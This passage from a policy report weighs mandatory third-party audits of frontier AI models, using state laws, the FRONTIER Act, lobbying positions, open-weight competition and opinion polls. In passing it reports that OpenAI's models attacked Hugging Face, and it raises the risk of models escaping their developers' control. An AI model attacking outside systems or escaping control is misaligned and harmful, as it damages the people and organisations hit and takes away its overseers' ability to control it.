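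The thresholds address most of the objection about direct costs, but incumbents can still gain in other ways. The first companies to be audited will help shape the methods and templates that later entrants have to use. Large customers might also demand a verifier's report from every supplier, including startups that the law exempts. Regulators could limit this advantage by publishing standard audit procedures and letting smaller companies buy a cheaper, narrower check.

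### Rules that suit the largest companies

Some advocates of stronger rules suspect that the companies support an undemanding law to head off a stricter one.

OpenAI's record gives some grounds for this suspicion. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that the company wanted the federal government to protect developers from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they volunteered their models for review. Lehane said the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". By September 2026 he was calling for mandatory national rules and supporting several state bills.

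Lehane says a recent jump in AI capabilities led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed. That is plausible, particularly after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. The company also had less to lose from supporting mandatory rules once states had begun to pass them, which may also help explain the change.

The provisions a company opposes or leaves out are a better test of whether its support for regulation is only tactical. Fathom pointed out that under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would hire their own auditors, without the conflict-of-interest protections that come with government licensing. CAISI would also set the methods for audits but not the outcomes that models must achieve. Those choices leave more power with developers. Anthropic's proposal would leave them with less, which is some evidence that its support is not only tactical.

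The FRONTIER Act lies between the two. It would license the verifiers but let the largest developers choose among them and, apparently, reject their recommendations. A company could reasonably support such a bill because it wanted scrutiny or because it expected the results to be acceptable.

### False assurance

An audit can make people feel safer than they are. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape Illinois's law and called it a huge step forward, but he warned that a developer could pass its audit and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outsiders to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

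Ninia Linero, representing the industry group TechNet, raised a related objection, telling Illinois legislators that the law would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. This objection applies more to the adequacy assessments that Wisor wants than to Illinois's compliance audits, which mainly compare developers' conduct with their written promises.

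False assurance can cancel out the benefit of checking. Suppose ten equally dangerous models are in use with inadequate safeguards, and verifiers catch five of them. If the developers fix those five, the total danger falls by half. But if customers are so reassured that they connect the other five to twice as many sensitive systems, the danger returns to its original level. If the developers also leave the five that were caught unfixed, the danger rises above that level.

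People already receive assurances from the developers. An imperfect outside check is better than relying on a company's word, provided that readers know its limits. An expert can find those limits in the full report, but a customer may see only the word "verified" in an advertisement. Congress could reduce this problem by barring developers from advertising a favourable report without stating its main limitations.

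### The pace of the race

The state laws don't limit how fast a company trains more capable models or how much computing power it uses. A developer could pass every audit while doubling its rate of progress. The FRONTIER Act also sets no such limits, except through its emergency orders. People who think the speed of development is the main danger would therefore say these rules address the wrong problem.

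Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the development of the most advanced models after this year's security breaches, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop development if it could not safeguard a system, and called for shared standards on when to do so. As the earlier example shows, such promises are hard to keep if a rival can gain by breaking them.

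Third-party verification could support an agreement among companies to limit training, although it does not slow anyone down by itself. Each company would want proof that the others were complying, and assessors who already had access to training records could provide some of it. They could not yet rule out a hidden training run, but they would have a head start over inspectors who first entered the companies after an agreement.

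Mandatory verification could also speed up the AI race. If safety reports made customers and investors more confident, developers would find it easier to sell models and raise money. This effect seems unlikely to matter much next to the hundreds of billions of dollars already going into AI, but it is a reason not to assume that greater confidence always means greater safety.

### Foreign developers and open weights

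American rules would protect people less if the same dangerous capabilities were available from developers abroad. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model led the open-weight rankings on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

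Moonshot, a foreign developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, though no American law required it to. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so Moonshot still released the weights of a model that was much better at hacking than its previous one.

American states could try to apply their laws to foreign companies that do business in them, but the states would struggle to inspect a laboratory in Beijing or collect a fine from a company with no American assets. They also couldn't do much about copies of a model already on thousands of private computers.

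Direct compliance costs are too small to support critics' argument that regulation would slow American developers until foreign ones overtook them. A company that spends $3 billion a year on development will not lose a lead of several months because it spends another 1 or 2 percent on compliance. Long delays could matter, especially if the government had to approve each model and did not have enough staff.

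American rules can offer only limited protection, which is a stronger argument against them than the threat to America's lead. If open-weight models are six months behind, stopping misuse of an American model delays the same misuse by roughly six months. The delay can still be valuable. Officials could learn from reports on internal models which dangerous capabilities are likely to become freely available, giving software companies time to fix flaws. Rules that keep stolen weights out of circulation would preserve some of that time.

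The lead offers less protection against models that escape their developers' control. An American company could have such an accident regardless of what Chinese companies release, so safeguards against it are worthwhile even if nobody else adopts them.

Lehane warned against turning frontier safety rules into restrictions on open weights. He wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. But he expected models developed around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If today's frontier models need outside verification because they are dangerous, equally capable open models would presumably need it next year too.

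### Reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work regardless of who built the model. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which leaves time to reform institutions.

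Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including some of the industry's strongest critics, whose main remedy is to slow the growth of AI capabilities. They also criticise those who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit technology around them. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, and Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient.

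The same approach suggests different spending priorities for catastrophic risk. A verifier can check whether one company's model refuses to help make a virus, while companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen every order for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used, including foreign and open-weight ones. OpenAI endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require these companies to follow federal screening standards. Screening would not stop someone who could make the DNA without a supplier.

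Developers still need oversight even if institutions become more resilient. A hospital can keep better backups, but it cannot know what an unreleased model is able to attack. If institutions change slowly, they also need early warning. Developers' incident reports and summaries of how they use their models internally could provide it, if officials passed useful warnings to the people who have to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would be more useful if it required officials to do this, with safeguards for secrets.

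### Surveys of experts and the public

Large majorities of Americans support mandatory checks, but the level of support depends on the alternative pollsters offer. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent favoured requiring independent review before deployment. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. When Napolitan News (2026) told people that strict rules might let countries like China lead in AI, more of them preferred limited regulation.

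| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Quinnipiac, reported by Claims Journal | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | How important it is for the US to establish guardrails for AI | 91% very or somewhat important |
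| Napolitan News | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | Limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 43% limited, 33% strict |

The Verasight question came closest to describing an outside audit. It asked about requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". It mentioned no drawbacks, and every respondent in the published results either supported or opposed the requirement, so the 89 percent probably includes many people with no firm view. The Napolitan News question was slanted the other way, because it mentioned a drawback of strict rules but none of limited ones.

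Illinois will require an audit by a firm that the developer chooses and pays, but none of the questions in the table describes this arrangement. Respondents might have been less enthusiastic if they had known about it. In the Verasight survey, 43 percent thought the rules proposed by AI companies were designed mainly to benefit those companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

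Other answers in the Quinnipiac poll suggest that people want more than verification. According to Claims Journal, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better. But 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the published results do not show how people would choose between that and slowing or stopping development.

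Experts have also supported outside audits. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded, and 98 percent of those agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. The sample was small, and people who already favoured safety measures may have been more likely to respond. The question was also about what companies should do, so respondents could agree and still oppose a legal requirement.
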